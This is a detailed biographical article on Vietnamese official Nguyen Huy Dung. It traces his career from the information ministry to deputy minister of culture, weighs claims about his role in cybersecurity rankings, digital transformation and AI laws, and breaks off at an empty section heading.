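# Nguyen Huy Dung: career of a Vietnamese digital technology official

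## Who is Nguyen Huy Dung, and how did his career begin?

Nguyen Huy Dung (Vietnamese: Nguyễn Huy Dũng; born 1983 in Hanoi) is a Vietnamese government official who has been a Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism since 21 May 2026. He made his career in information technology. He joined the Ministry of Information and Communications, which then oversaw telecommunications, information technology and the press. He entered as a specialist, ran two of its agencies, and was a deputy minister there from 2020 to 2024. He then chaired the government of Thai Nguyen, a province north of Hanoi, and worked full-time for the Communist Party committee that directs national policy on science and digital technology. Vietnamese speakers address people by the last part of their name, so he is called Deputy Minister Dung.

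Prime Minister Le Minh Hung appointed Nguyen Huy Dung deputy minister of culture by Decision 919 (Chí Long, *Mr. Nguyen Huy Dung holds the position of Deputy Minister of Culture*, 2026). He has continued to work on technology since then. On 9 June the prime minister added him to the Government's steering committee on science, technology, innovation, digital transformation and Project 06, a scheme for population data and electronic identity (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Thứ trưởng Bộ VHTT&DL Nguyễn Huy Dũng làm Ủy viên BCĐ*, 2026). By the next day he was also deputy head of the committee's support team (Báo Văn Hóa, *Thứ trưởng Nguyễn Huy Dũng làm Tổ phó Tổ Giúp việc BCĐ*, 2026).

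Other parts of the job are new to him. In August he chaired a meeting of the teams drafting a law on cultural industries, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Không vì tiến độ mà đánh đổi chất lượng xây dựng* (2026). He still held the post on 27 November, when he told the Vietnam Fine Arts Museum that technology was a means of carrying out its mission. By then the museum had digitised more than 20,000 objects, including nine national treasures, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Thứ trưởng Nguyễn Huy Dũng* (2026).

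Few dates are available for his early posts. Trong Dat, who covered the 2020 appointment for the news site VietNamNet, wrote that Dung had spent 13 years in the ministry and listed his posts in order, but without years. The record is more precise from 2024 because Phạm (2024), in *Approving the election results of the Chairman of the People's Committee*, dated each decision. Hang Nga (2025), in *Chairman Nguyen Huy Dung works with FPT Leader on digital transformation*, reported on his work as provincial chairman in March 2025.

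| Date | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | Specialist, Ministry of Information and Communications | Trong Dat |
| Between 2007 and 2020 | Deputy director, Authority of Information Security | Trong Dat |
| Between 2007 and 2020 | Director, Authority of Information Security | Trong Dat |
| Until 2020 | Director, Authority of Information Technology Application | Trong Dat |
| 2020 to August 2024 | Deputy Minister of Information and Communications | Phạm |
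| During 2020–2024 | Vice president, Vietnam Youth Federation and National Cyber Security Association | Phạm |
| 27 August 2024 | Deputy secretary, Thai Nguyen Provincial Party Committee | Phạm |
| 6 September 2024 | Chairman, Thai Nguyen Provincial People's Committee (still in post on 7 March 2025) | Phạm; Hang Nga |
| By May 2026 | Alternate member, Communist Party Central Committee | Chí Long |
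| Until May 2026 | Full-time member, Central Steering Committee for Science, Technology, Innovation and Digital Transformation | Chí Long |
| 21 May 2026 | Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism | Chí Long |
| 9 June 2026 | Member, Government steering committee on science, technology, innovation, digital transformation and Project 06 | Báo Điện tử Chính phủ |
| By 10 June 2026 | Deputy head of that committee's support team | Báo Văn Hóa |

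### Ministries and the party

A minister heads each Vietnamese ministry, with several deputies appointed by the prime minister. The Ministry of Information and Communications had five deputy ministers when The Investor listed them: Dung, Phan Tam, Pham Duc Long, Nguyen Thanh Lam and Bui Hoang Phuong. The government sets a ministry's tasks, powers and structure by decree, on the minister's proposal. Chính phủ's *Nghị định Quy định chức năng, nhiệm vụ, quyền hạn* (2013) set them for this ministry in October 2013.

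The authorities rank below the deputy ministers, and each has its own director and field. Translators use "authority" and "department" more or less interchangeably for the Vietnamese word *cục*, so the Department of Information Security in one biography is the same body as the Authority of Information Security in another. The Authority of Information Technology Application is also called the "Department of Informatization".

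A letter from late in Dung's first year as deputy minister shows part of the chain of command. In it, the Authority of Information Security (Cục An toàn thông tin, 2020) warned of security flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. A deputy director signed on the director's behalf, and the recipient list names Deputy Minister Dung, "for report", ahead of the director.

Vietnam's Communist Party has its own hierarchy alongside the state's, with a committee in every province and a Central Committee above them. Senior officials usually hold a rank in both, and the party rank tends to come first. On 27 August 2024 the party's Secretariat, which handles its daily business, sent Dung to Thai Nguyen as deputy secretary of the provincial party committee. Ten days later the provincial People's Council, the local assembly, elected him chairman of the People's Committee, the province's executive. He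 took 98.43 percent of the vote, according to Báo Thái Nguyên's *Prime Minister approves election results of Chairman of Thai Nguyen* (2024). Pham Minh Chinh, then prime minister, approved the result on 14 September, along with the previous chairman's removal to another assignment.

His seat as an alternate member of the Central Committee, a rank below the 180 full members, is also a party position, which he holds alongside his job as deputy minister. In March 2025, the government merged the old information ministry into the Ministry of Science and Technology. VnExpress reported that the old ministry's press and publishing work moved to the culture ministry, where Dung now serves.

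### Education

Dung attended the High School for Gifted Students attached to Hanoi's teacher training university, and then the Hanoi University of Technology. The high school is one of the selective schools that educate many of Vietnam's scientists and engineers. While a student, he won a full scholarship to study information technology in Singapore. Trong Dat calls the institution the "National Technology University (NTU)", almost certainly a mistake for Nanyang Technological University, which has the same initials.

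Sources differ on his degrees. In 2024, Phạm and Báo Thái Nguyên both reported that he had a master's degree in information technology and had graduated from a university in Singapore, but neither made clear whether the master's was the Singapore degree. Both also listed "advanced political theory", a qualification from the party's training for senior officials. The 2026 reports did not mention a master's. Chí Long described him as an information technology engineer with a bachelor's degree in economics, as did Khanh Phuong (2026) in *New Deputy Minister of Culture, Sports and Tourism appointed*, for the government's news service. Tran, writing for VietNamNet, similarly described him as an engineer and economics graduate.

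These accounts need not conflict, since one person could hold all three qualifications, and "engineer" in Vietnam is the title that goes with a first degree from a technical university. But none of these biographies lists all three, and none includes where or when he took the economics degree. The 2026 versions are worded so similarly that they probably come from a single official text, so their agreement adds little evidence.

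### Thirteen years in the ministry

He joined the ministry in about 2007, at 23 or 24, judging by the 13 years he had spent there before his 2020 appointment. In 2010 he was one of ten winners of the Golden Globe Award, which the Ho Chi Minh Communist Youth Union gives to outstanding young people. The award is the only dated event in his public biography between his studies and 2020.

He first rose through the Authority of Information Security, as deputy director and then director. The agency issues guidance on protecting networks and warnings about their weaknesses. Cục An toàn thông tin's *Hướng dẫn bảo đảm an toàn thông tin* (2020), a typical example, is a June 2020 letter on securing the data centres that serve electronic government. It went to the technology units of central ministries, the information departments of every province, state corporations, and companies operating data centres.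 The directorship was a useful step for a young official partly because the holder dealt with nearly every public body in the country.

From there he moved to the Authority of Information Technology Application, which advised on and regulated the use of information technology in state agencies, businesses and the wider community, according to Thuy Dung's *New Deputy Minister of Information and Communications appointed*. Trong Dat describes Nguyen Huy Dung as an adviser, editor and organiser for the National Digital Transformation Programme, the 2020 plan to move administration and the economy onto digital systems. The government also released a Covid-19 contact-tracing app that year, but neither Trong Dat's profile nor the biographies that accompanied his appointments in 2024 and 2026 mention him having a role in it.

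By 2021, the security agency had a different director, Nguyen Thanh Phuc, according to VietNamNet. Dung had by then become a deputy minister at the age of 37. At his appointment ceremony, the minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, welcomed having "a Deputy Minister who is an IT expert" and said that Dung was the only deputy minister in Vietnam born in the 1980s.

### The 50-place rise

Trong Dat's article on Dung's appointment describes him as the person who helped Vietnam climb 50 places in a world ranking of information safety between 2017 and 2019. Appointment notices tend to flatter, but this claim is specific enough to check.

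The ranking is the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. VietNamNet reported at the time that Vietnam came 101st of 193 countries in the 2017 edition, with a score of 0.245 out of 1. In the 2018 edition it came 50th of 175 with 0.693, according to the Ministry of Information and Communications in *Vietnam jumps 50 places on global cybersecurity index* (2019). That is a rise of 51 places, not the 50 in the title. The difference may come from a correction, since ITU (2017) published an updated version of its report with a revised ranking. The shorter 2018 list makes the rise in rank look larger, but the score also nearly tripled, so the shorter list doesn't explain the whole rise.

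The improvement was narrower than the phrase "information safety" suggests, because the index surveys governments' commitment to cybersecurity. It combines 25 indicators under five headings: law, technical measures, organisation, training and other capacity building, and cooperation. A country scores higher by passing laws, founding response teams and signing agreements, whether or not its networks become harder to break into. VietNamNet attributed Vietnam's fall of 25 places in 2017 to attacks on Vietnamese airlines and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, but that explanation fits poorly with an index of government commitment.

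An agency director also could not have produced the rise alone, because legislation needs the National Assembly and international cooperation involves other ministries. The whole ministry was working to improve the ranking, with an official target of 70th place, which it beat by 20 places. The minister also ran his own campaign. In 2019, Hanoi Times reported that he was requiring every state agency to have at least one unit or company responsible for its network security, and that he had announced a hub in Vietnam for sharing security information across Southeast Asia.

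Vietnam continued to climb after Dung changed jobs, reaching 25th in the next edition with 94.59 points out of 100 and full marks for law and cooperation, according to Kinh tế & Đô thị's *Vietnam ranks 25th in Global Cybersecurity Index 2020*. As deputy minister he still received the security agency's reports, so the continued rise is weaker evidence against his influence than it looks. It is fair to say he helped, but how much depends on how long he was director during 2017–2019, and his biographies do not date the directorship.

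### Which cybersecurity law?

The other claim is that Dung worked on Vietnam's cybersecurity laws, standards and technical regulations, "including the Law on Cybersecurity" and its implementing documents. In 2020 Vietnam had two laws that an English writer might call by that name.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Cyber-Information Security on 19 November 2015, and it took effect on 1 July 2016. It was the country's first comprehensive law on the subject, replacing rules scattered across the statutes on information technology, telecommunications and electronic transactions, as the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins explained in *New Law on Cyber Security in Vietnam* (2016). The law was largely technical. Its English text, *Law No.86 2015* (2015), defines cyber-information security as protecting information and information systems from illegal access, use, disclosure, interruption, alteration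 or sabotage, and also covers cryptography, technical standards, the trade in security products and staff training.

The Law on Cybersecurity in force when Dung became deputy minister dated from 2018 and differed in tone from the 2015 law. *The Law on Cyber Security 2018* (2018) places cybersecurity under the leadership of the Communist Party, calls for the combined strength of the political system and the whole nation, and gives the key role to professional protection forces. Accounts of the two laws generally name the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as the lead drafter of the 2018 law, and the Ministry of Information and Communications as the lead drafter of the 2015 law.

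The 2015 law is therefore the more likely meaning. Translators were already confusing the two laws' names, as the law firm's headline about the 2015 law shows. The reference to implementing documents also fits. When the Authority of Information Security wrote to data centre operators in June 2020, it cited first the 2015 law and then a 2016 decree on protecting information systems according to their security level. The agency worked with such rules daily. Dung may also have commented on the 2018 law, since ministries routinely consult one another on bills, but that would be a much smaller role than drafting it.

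Even for the 2015 law, Dung's contribution is hard to measure. Trong Dat lists his work on such texts as studying, advising, editing and presiding, which covers almost any role an official can have in a bill. Dung had been in the ministry for about eight years when the law passed, but none of the biographies gives his rank at the time.

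## What was he responsible for as deputy minister from 2020 to 2024?

Dung oversaw most of the ministry's digital work. When he joined the culture ministry in May 2026, Tran Thuong and Chí Long both listed six fields he had overseen: network security, digital transformation, digital infrastructure, digital government, the digital economy and digital society. These lists were written afterwards, and ministers sometimes redistribute work among their deputies, so he may not have held all six for the whole four years.

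Nguyen Xuan Phuc, then prime minister, appointed him deputy minister in 2020. Neither Thuy Dung's government notice nor Trong Dat's report on the ceremony gives the exact date. Minister Nguyen Manh Hung called it "a happy day for the entire ICT [information and communications technology] industry". In the published English, he adds that the ministry had had an IT expert as deputy minister "for a long time". This is probably a mistranslation, since celebrating the appointment makes sense only if the ministry had long lacked one.

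His background was useful because the ministry covered the press, publishing and broadcasting as well as technology, and its deputy ministers came from across these fields. Nguyen Thanh Lam, for example, joined Vietnam Television as a French-language editor in 1993 and worked there for two decades, according to the Ministry of Information and Communications' *Prime Minister appoints new Deputy Minister of Information and Communications*. Bui Hoang Phuong, who became a deputy minister in November 2023, had run the ministry's personnel department, Thuy Dung reported. Meanwhile, the government had just put the ministry in charge of national digital transformation.

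### Who was responsible for the digital technology industry?

The six fields do not include the digital technology industry, meaning the companies that make digital products and services. On 4 November 2024, two months after Dung became chairman in Thai Nguyen, Minister Hung signed a new division of work that made Bui Hoang Phuong responsible for the industry. Phuong also took on postal services, the press and publishing, according to Khánh An in *Deputy Minister Bui Hoang Phuong as spokesperson of the Ministry of Information*.

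Phuong had been a deputy minister for less than a year when Dung left, so someone other than Phuong must have covered the industry for most of Dung's term. That could have been Dung himself for a time, although his later biographies do not credit him with it.

Most of Dung's fields went to Pham Duc Long, whose assignment gives some idea of what Dung's work involved. According to Khánh An, the units Long supervised included the departments for information security, national digital transformation, and the digital economy and digital society, as well as the National Center for Electronic Authentication. But Long's job was wider than the one described in Dung's biographies, because it also covered radio, television and digital content. Phuong, not Long, took charge of digital transformation within the ministry.

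### The National Digital Transformation Programme

The programme, which the government adopted on 3 June 2020, has three parts. Digital government means moving public services and officials' own paperwork online. The digital economy covers both technology companies and the use of digital technology in other industries. Digital society is about ordinary people, who need an internet connection, a way to pay electronically and the skills to use both.

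The programme set targets for 2025 and higher ones for 2030. These are some of the main ones:

| Measure | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Public services available fully online | 80% | 100% |
| Ministry and province work files processed online | 90% | 100% |
| Place in the United Nations e-government ranking | Top 70 | Top 50 |
| Digital economy as a share of GDP | 20% | 30% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | At least 7% | At least 8% |
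| Adults with an electronic payment account | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Place in the Global Cybersecurity Index | Top 40 | Top 30 |

Vietnam met the cybersecurity target early, by coming 25th in the 2020 edition of the index.

Trong Dat mentioned Dung's work on the programme in an article about his promotion, so Dung must have started that work while he was still an agency director. It is unclear which parts of the text were his. If his later biographies are right, he was responsible for all three parts as deputy minister.

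Others were responsible for much of the implementation. Every ministry and province had to draw up its own plan, and its head was accountable for the results. From September 2021, a national committee chaired by the prime minister coordinated their work. The Ministry of Information and Communications gave them guidance and measured their progress.

It published the first scores in 2021, for the year 2020. The Ministry of Information and Communications' *Công bố kết quả xếp hạng chuyển đổi số cấp bộ* (2021) explains that each ministry could earn up to 500 points under seven headings:

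- awareness of digital transformation
- institutions and rules
- infrastructure and platforms
- information and data
- digital transformation activities
- network security
- training

These headings covered 42 component indicators and 111 criteria. Activities had the most criteria, with 34, while network security had nine. Ministries received only an overall result, but the provincial index scored digital government, economy and society separately. Da Nang, a city on the central coast, came first in the provincial index.

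The rankings gave ministers and provincial chairmen a reason to care about the programme, because nobody wants to rank last in public. They are weaker evidence that the programme worked, because the ministry leading it also chose the criteria and awarded the points, and the Authority of Information Technology Application, which Dung had run until his promotion, produced the ranking. Several headings, such as awareness and training, cover preparation, so an agency could score well on them before its services to the public improved.

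### The 20 percent target

Measuring the digital economy was contentious. Vietnam's General Statistics Office put the digital economy's share of GDP at 12.66 percent in 2020. To reach 20 percent in 2025, the share had to rise by nearly 1.5 percentage points a year.

By the ministry's estimates, it was growing faster than that. The statistics office later published its own series, and in that one the share hardly moved:

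| Year | Ministry's estimate | General Statistics Office |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 12.66% |
| 2021 | 11.91% | 12.88% |
| 2022 | 14.26% | 12.63% |
| 2023 | 16.5% | 12.33% |

The two figures for 2023 differ by more than four percentage points, or about $18 billion in an economy of some $430 billion. Judging by the ministry's figures, Vietnam was on course for the target, but judging by the statistics office's, the share was slightly lower in Dung's last full year than in the year he took office. The statistics office put the share at 14.02 percent in 2025, up 1.36 points in five years, which is less than a fifth of the gain the target required.

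The statistics office's figures are the better guide, because the office had no programme to defend and its job is to measure the whole economy consistently. Digital business may have grown even if its share of GDP did not, since GDP itself grew quickly in most of these years. The result is also not a fair measure of one deputy minister, because the digital economy includes factories that make phones and computers for export, and their output depends far more on foreign demand than on anything the Ministry of Information and Communications did.

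### Online services and the UN ranking

In 2020 Vietnam graded online services on four levels, and the target was for 80 percent to reach level 4, at which a person could apply, pay and get the result without visiting an office. In June 2022 a government decree replaced the four levels with two categories, fully online and partly online. This changed what the target meant and made figures from before and after the decree hard to compare.

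A more basic criticism was that agencies could meet the target by putting services online that few people used. By the end of 2021, agencies had moved nearly all the services they considered eligible to level 4, but people still filed most of their applications on paper. The government responded by paying more attention to the share of applications filed online, which is a better measure of whether the services are useful and is harder for officials to improve on their own.

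The United Nations' E-Government Development Index averages scores for online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital (mostly education). Vietnam ranked 86th in both 2020 and 2022, with a score of 0.6787 out of 1 in 2022. In the 2024 edition it scored 0.7709 and rose to 71st, one place short of the target for 2025.

That edition came out in September 2024, just after Dung left for Thai Nguyen, so most of the improvement it recorded happened during his term. This is the best independent evidence in the programme's favour. He can share the credit for online services and infrastructure, both in his portfolio, but another ministry was responsible for schooling.

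### Covid-19 in the south

In mid-2021, as Vietnam's worst Covid-19 outbreak was spreading in the south, the ministry chose Dung to direct a forward command that would help southern provinces use technology against the disease. The assignment appears in a ministry notice about its half-yearly conference, which the Bac Giang Department of Information and Communications posted online.

By then, Vietnam was using digital tools for health declarations, contact tracing, testing and vaccination records. Many people complained about needing several overlapping apps, and on 30 September 2021 the government launched a single app, PC-Covid, to replace them. It is hard to say what Dung's command contributed to this, or how much it helped the provinces it was meant to support.

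### Young Global Leader

In 2023 the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, chose Dung as a Young Global Leader. It announced that year's class of nearly 100 people on 14 March and described them as the most promising leaders under 40 (World Economic Forum, 2023). Dung, born in 1983, was close to the age limit.

According to Tran Thuong, the selection recognised his contributions to international cooperation and the use of digital technology in social and economic development. The Forum picks people it expects to have successful careers, and it noted in its announcement that earlier members had become heads of state or won Nobel Prizes. The selection suggests that Dung had a reputation outside Vietnam by age 40, but the Forum was not assessing the programme he helped to run.

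## Did he become Deputy Minister of Science and Technology after the 2025 merger?

Dung was not one of the five deputy ministers of Science and Technology after the Ministry of Information and Communications was merged into that ministry on 1 March 2025. He had left the old ministry about six months earlier and was running Thai Nguyen province. The mistaken claim that he held the post probably goes back to an English-language government notice of May 2026, which attached the new ministry's name to his old job.

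He had moved to the province in August 2024, and its assembly elected him chairman the next month. His term ran to 2026, according to Báo Thái Nguyên, so a return to a ministry in spring 2025 would have cut it short.

### The merger

The merger was part of a reorganisation that cut Vietnam's ministries and ministry-level agencies from 22 to 17. On 18 February 2025 the National Assembly approved Nguyen Manh Hung, Dung's former minister, as head of the enlarged science ministry. The next day the prime minister signed Decisions 318 and 366, which transferred Pham Duc Long and Bui Hoang Phuong from the information ministry to the science ministry for five-year terms.

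They joined three deputy ministers already at the science ministry: Bui The Duy, Le Xuan Dinh and Hoang Minh. The Ministry of Information and Communications' *Two deputy ministers appointed to Ministry of Science and Technology* (2025), an account of the ceremony on 1 March, lists all five, as does Minh Hạnh's *New structure of the Ministry of Science and Technology after the merger*. Long had taken over most of Dung's fields in November 2024, so Long brought those fields into the new ministry.

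The government's Decree 55 lists the ministry's 37 tasks and powers and its 25 units. The ministry kept its older fields, such as intellectual property, technical standards and nuclear safety. It also took on postal services, telecommunications, the digital technology industry, national digital transformation, digital government, the digital economy and digital society.

That covers everything Dung had overseen as deputy minister except network security, which Minh Hạnh did not list because the Ministry of Public Security took it over. The Department of Information Security, where Dung had risen to director, had up to three months to settle its finances, staffing and other unfinished business.

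### Thai Nguyen in the first week of March

Two local reports from just after the merger describe Dung as chairman of the Thai Nguyen People's Committee and deputy secretary of the provincial party committee. *Appointing Head of Thai Nguyen Industrial Parks' Management Board* (Hang Nga, 2025) says that on 3 March, two days after the ceremony in Hanoi, he gave the new head of the province's industrial parks board a letter of appointment. The other report says that he met the leaders of FPT, one of Vietnam's largest technology companies, on 7 March. Someone who had just become a deputy minister in Hanoi would be unlikely to present provincial appointments.

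### Where the wrong title came from

On 22 May 2026, the day after Dung joined the culture ministry, Khanh Phuong published a short biography of him on the government's English news site. It listed him as a former "Deputy Minister of Science and Technology in charge of network security" and five other fields. Tran listed the same six fields but placed the job at "the former Ministry of Information and Communications".

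Tran's version is correct. Even in Khanh Phuong's biography, the deputy minister post comes before the Thai Nguyen chairmanship, which began in September 2024, before the merged ministry existed. The mention of network security also points to the old ministry, since the new one no longer handled that field. The 2024 reports, written when he changed jobs, all give his title as Deputy Minister of Information and Communications.

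Neither the news site nor the government has explained the wording, so the cause of the mistake can only be inferred. Chí Long published a biography nearly identical to Khanh Phuong's, but it names no ministry for this post and calls Dung only "Deputy Minister in charge of" the six fields. If the official text behind both was worded like that, an English writer had to work out which ministry it meant. By 2026 most of those fields belonged to the Ministry of Science and Technology, so the writer probably used the successor's name for the old ministry.

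Readers could also confuse Dung with Bui Hoang Phuong, who did become Deputy Minister of Science and Technology after the merger. Both men were born in 1983, were deputy ministers at the information ministry, and became alternate members of the party's Central Committee in January 2026. VietNamNet's report on that election listed them one after the other, Phuong as Deputy Minister of Science and Technology and Dung as a specialist on the Central Steering Committee.

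The March 2025 reports don't rule out a later appointment to the science ministry, after he left Thai Nguyen. But by January 2026 VietNamNet was reporting him in a different job, and neither Tran nor Chí Long mentions a second term as deputy minister before he joined the culture ministry. Such a senior appointment would have required a decision by the prime minister, and it would be odd for his official biographies to omit it.

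### Chairman of Thai Nguyen

As chairman of Thai Nguyen, Dung was responsible for the whole provincial administration, most of which had little to do with technology. On 3 March, for example, he presented the appointment of Ha Van Duong, the province's former director of planning and investment, as head of the industrial parks board. The board's previous head, Le Kim Phuc, became director of finance. Provinces across Vietnam were merging their planning departments into their finance departments at the time, so Dung was carrying out a local version of the reorganisation that abolished his old ministry.

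Hang Nga reported that Dung, at a meeting with FPT, described Resolution 57, the Politburo's December 2024 resolution on science and digital transformation, as a "guiding principle" for Thai Nguyen. He asked FPT to look into building a data centre and a high-performance computing centre in the province, and offered Thai Nguyen University's 81,000 students as a source of staff.

He also asked for help with online commerce, computer graphics, digital film and digital art. The province had already built a digital film studio and expected to release a film in May 2025. Another idea was "sound tourism", in which visitors would drink tea while listening to the sounds of the province. He wanted tea to become a billion-dollar industry and hoped FPT, a large exporter, would help sell it abroad.

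Hang Nga did not report FPT agreeing to any of these requests. Dung also had little time left to pursue them. *Prime Minister appoints Chairpersons of newly-merged cities and provinces* (Huong Giang, 2025) lists Pham Hoang Son as chairman from 1 July 2025. By then Thai Nguyen had absorbed its northern neighbour Bac Kan in a national reform that reduced the number of provinces and large cities from 63 to 34.

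The prime minister appointed Son and 22 other chairmen together, all of them already deputy secretaries of party committees. Dung had held the same two posts. He left the chairmanship between 7 March and 1 July, after less than ten months.

### The Central Steering Committee

His next known job was with the Central Steering Committee for Science, Technology, Innovation and Digital Transformation. According to VGP, the government's news service, the party created this committee to direct work under Resolution 57, and General Secretary To Lam led it when it debuted in January 2025.

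It is unclear when Dung joined. He was there by January 2026, at least six months after he left Thai Nguyen, but he may have joined right after leaving.

Translators have called him a "specialized member", a "full-time member" and a "specialist". All three probably translate *chuyên trách*, which describes someone who does a particular job full-time, so "full-time member" is the best translation. Most of his colleagues on the committee were ministers or party leaders who also had large organisations to run, and they could give the committee only part of their time.

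Judging only by the title, a full-time member presumably kept the work going between meetings by preparing decisions and checking whether ministries and provinces had carried them out. Tran reported that the Politburo's Regulation 230 sets out the committee's functions and its members' powers, but did not describe a full-time member's duties. The biographies of Dung do not describe what he worked on.

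### The January 2026 party election

At its 14th congress in January 2026, the Communist Party chose Dung as an alternate member of its new Central Committee. Alternates can attend the committee's meetings and speak, but cannot vote.

He was one of 16 new alternates, five of them born in 1983, according to VietNamNet. That makes him young for the Central Committee, but not exceptionally so. The youngest alternate, the youth union official Nguyen Minh Triet, was born in 1988. The youngest full member, Ton Ngoc Hanh, was born in 1980, so nobody Dung's age became a full member.

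An alternate seat can lead to a full one, as it did for Hanh, who was an alternate in the previous term. But not all alternates are promoted. Mua A Vang, an official from the mountain province of Dien Bien who was also born in 1983, was an alternate in the previous term and remained one.

### Deputy minister of culture

Four months after the congress, Dung became one of six deputy ministers at the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, where the minister is Lam Thi Phuong Thanh. According to Tran, the other five were Hoang Dao Cuong, Ho An Phong, Phan Tam, Ta Quang Dong and Trinh Thi Thuy. Phan Tam and Dung had also been deputy ministers together at the information ministry.

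The three notices of Dung's appointment do not list the fields he would oversee. His meetings on the cultural industries law and at the Vietnam Fine Arts Museum suggest that his portfolio combines technology and cultural industries. Báo Văn Hóa reported that at the museum he spoke of using technology to reach a wider public and develop cultural industries. These ideas resemble the plans for film, digital art and tourism that he had put to FPT in Thai Nguyen. But a deputy minister can chair a meeting outside his fields, so two events are not enough to establish his portfolio.

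By June he was working on national technology policy again, as a member of the Government's steering committee and deputy head of its support team. The prime minister appointed him to the support team post in Decision 1035, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Bổ sung thành viên Tổ Giúp việc BCĐ về phát triển KHCN* (2026).

The Government's steering committee is easily confused with the party's Central Steering Committee because their names are almost the same. The Government's committee coordinates work involving several ministries. According to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, it advises the prime minister on national strategies and programmes, comments on plans that need the government's approval, and checks whether ministries and provinces are meeting their targets. It also deals with administrative reform. The party's committee has a wider reach, with members from the National Assembly, the courts, the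 prosecution service and the Vietnam Fatherland Front, the umbrella body for the country's mass organisations.

Dung was no longer on the party's committee by the end of July 2026. The party had already changed the committee's membership once that year, when To Lam stayed on as head and Nguyen Manh Hung, by then a former science minister, left. On 30 July, To Lam signed Decision 208, which made Le Minh Hung the head. To Lam said the change shifted the focus of the work as well as the division of duties, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Thủ tướng Lê Minh Hưng làm Trưởng Ban Chỉ đạo Trung ương* (2026).

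The Ministry of Public Security's *Personnel of Central Steering Committee on Development of Science, Technology, Innovation* (2026), published on 6 August, lists all 31 members. The list includes Dung's minister, Lam Thi Phuong Thanh, but not Dung. His absence need not reflect badly on him. All 31 members hold another senior office, and the only deputy minister among them is Nguyen Van Long of the Ministry of Public Security, whose minister is the committee's standing deputy head.

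Dung probably gave up his seat when he changed jobs in May. It would make little sense for someone with a ministry post to remain a full-time member, and Chí Long described the prime minister's decision as one "receiving and appointing" him, which suits a transfer from a party body into the government.

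## What has he said about AI, and what part did he have in Vietnam's technology laws?

Dung has left very little public record on AI. There is no known remark on it in his own words from any position he held, and no known statement on severe AI risk. He may have addressed the subject without being reported, since Vietnamese newspapers tend to quote the minister rather than the deputies, and his work at the Central Steering Committee, where AI policy would have come up often, received almost no coverage.

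His part in the technology laws is also unclear. Vietnam passed two laws in 2025 that regulate AI, the Law on Digital Technology Industry and the Law on Artificial Intelligence. He was a deputy minister at the ministry that was drafting the first, but he left before it reached the National Assembly. Officials at the science ministry, where he never worked, led the work on the second.

### The FPT meeting

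The nearest thing to a statement on AI comes from his meeting with FPT on 7 March 2025, when he was chairman of Thai Nguyen. Of the two accounts of the meeting, only the company's mentions AI. According to FPT (2025), "provincial leaders" wanted the company to develop "AI-driven solutions" to improve young workers' skills. Hang Nga, writing for the provincial newspaper, reported only Dung's hope that FPT would make use of the university's students.

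He may well have made the request, since he was the province's senior representative present. But FPT named him when it reported his remarks on Resolution 57, and used "provincial leaders" in the sentence on AI. FPT also sells AI products, so its writer had a reason to describe a general request for help with training as one about AI.

The company's account is imprecise elsewhere too. The company writes that Thai Nguyen University takes in 81,000 new students every year, which would imply an implausible total of some 300,000. Hang Nga gives 81,000 as the total. One unattributed sentence from such an account is not enough to establish Dung's view.

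The high-performance computing centre he asked for is not much better evidence. Such a centre can train AI models, but it can also run engineering simulations or render film effects, and the province had just built a digital film studio.

FPT made the only clear commitment on AI, promising to focus on AI training. Its chief executive, Nguyen Van Khoa, also proposed teaching science, technology and robotics from middle school, to give the province a skilled workforce in five to ten years. The company gave no budget or starting date.

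### AI at the information ministry

While Dung was at the Ministry of Information and Communications, it said a lot about both the uses and harms of AI. The main use it promoted was virtual assistants, software that helps officials find rules and answer questions. At a conference on 30 June 2023, Minister Nguyen Manh Hung stressed the importance of developing them for public employees, according to Báo Trà Vinh (2023). Digital government was in Dung's portfolio, so he probably worked on the policy.

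In 2023, the Authority of Information Security published a list of 24 common online frauds, including deepfake video calls, in which scammers use AI to imitate the face or voice of someone the victim knows. Network security was one of Dung's fields, but the warning came from the agency, not from him.

Dung attended the launch of an AI faculty at the Posts and Telecommunications Institute of Technology in Hanoi on 28 August 2024, along with Hung and three other deputy ministers. Báo Trà Vinh (2024) reported that the faculty began with seven staff, six of them lecturers transferred from other faculties. The newspaper still called Dung a deputy minister, but the party had assigned him to Thai Nguyen the day before, so the launch must have been one of his last events at the ministry.

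### The 2021 AI strategy

Vietnam's first national AI strategy also dates from his time as deputy minister. The prime minister issued it as Decision 127 on 26 January 2021. Its goal was for Vietnam to rank among the top four countries in Southeast Asia for AI by 2030, and among the top 50 in the world.

Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology led work on the national AI strategy, even though the information ministry was in charge of digital transformation. The strategy's English translation, *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application through 2030* (2021), carries the name of the science ministry's Department of High Technology. Dung's ministry, like others, had duties under the strategy, but that does not make him one of its authors.

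### The Law on Digital Technology Industry

The information ministry drafted this law and released a version for public comment in mid-2024, during Dung's last months there. Hung presented the bill to the National Assembly that November. The Assembly passed it on 14 June 2025, after the information ministry had merged into the science ministry. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, though a few provisions applied from July 2025.

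It is mainly a law to help an industry grow. It offers incentives for semiconductors, data centres and skilled workers, lets companies test new products under relaxed rules, and gives digital assets such as cryptocurrencies a legal status. It also has a short chapter on AI, which singles out two kinds of system for closer control:

- **High-risk systems** could seriously harm people's health or rights, or the public interest.
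- **High-impact systems** serve many purposes and have a large number of users.

The chapter also requires an identifying mark on digital products that AI has generated. It left most of the detail to later government rules.

Dung could have worked on the draft, and a deputy minister with his background would at least have had the chance to comment on it. The case for a larger role is weak. His official biographies don't credit him with the industry or the law, and he was running a province when the bill went to the Assembly and deputies began asking for changes.

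He is more likely to have influenced the Law on Electronic Transactions. The same ministry drafted it, and the Assembly passed it on 22 June 2023, in the middle of his term. It replaced a 2005 law and sets the rules for electronic signatures, contracts and records. Digital government and the digital economy, which were his fields, both depend on them. His own contribution to the text is not documented, so this inference rests on his portfolio and the dates.

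### The Law on Artificial Intelligence

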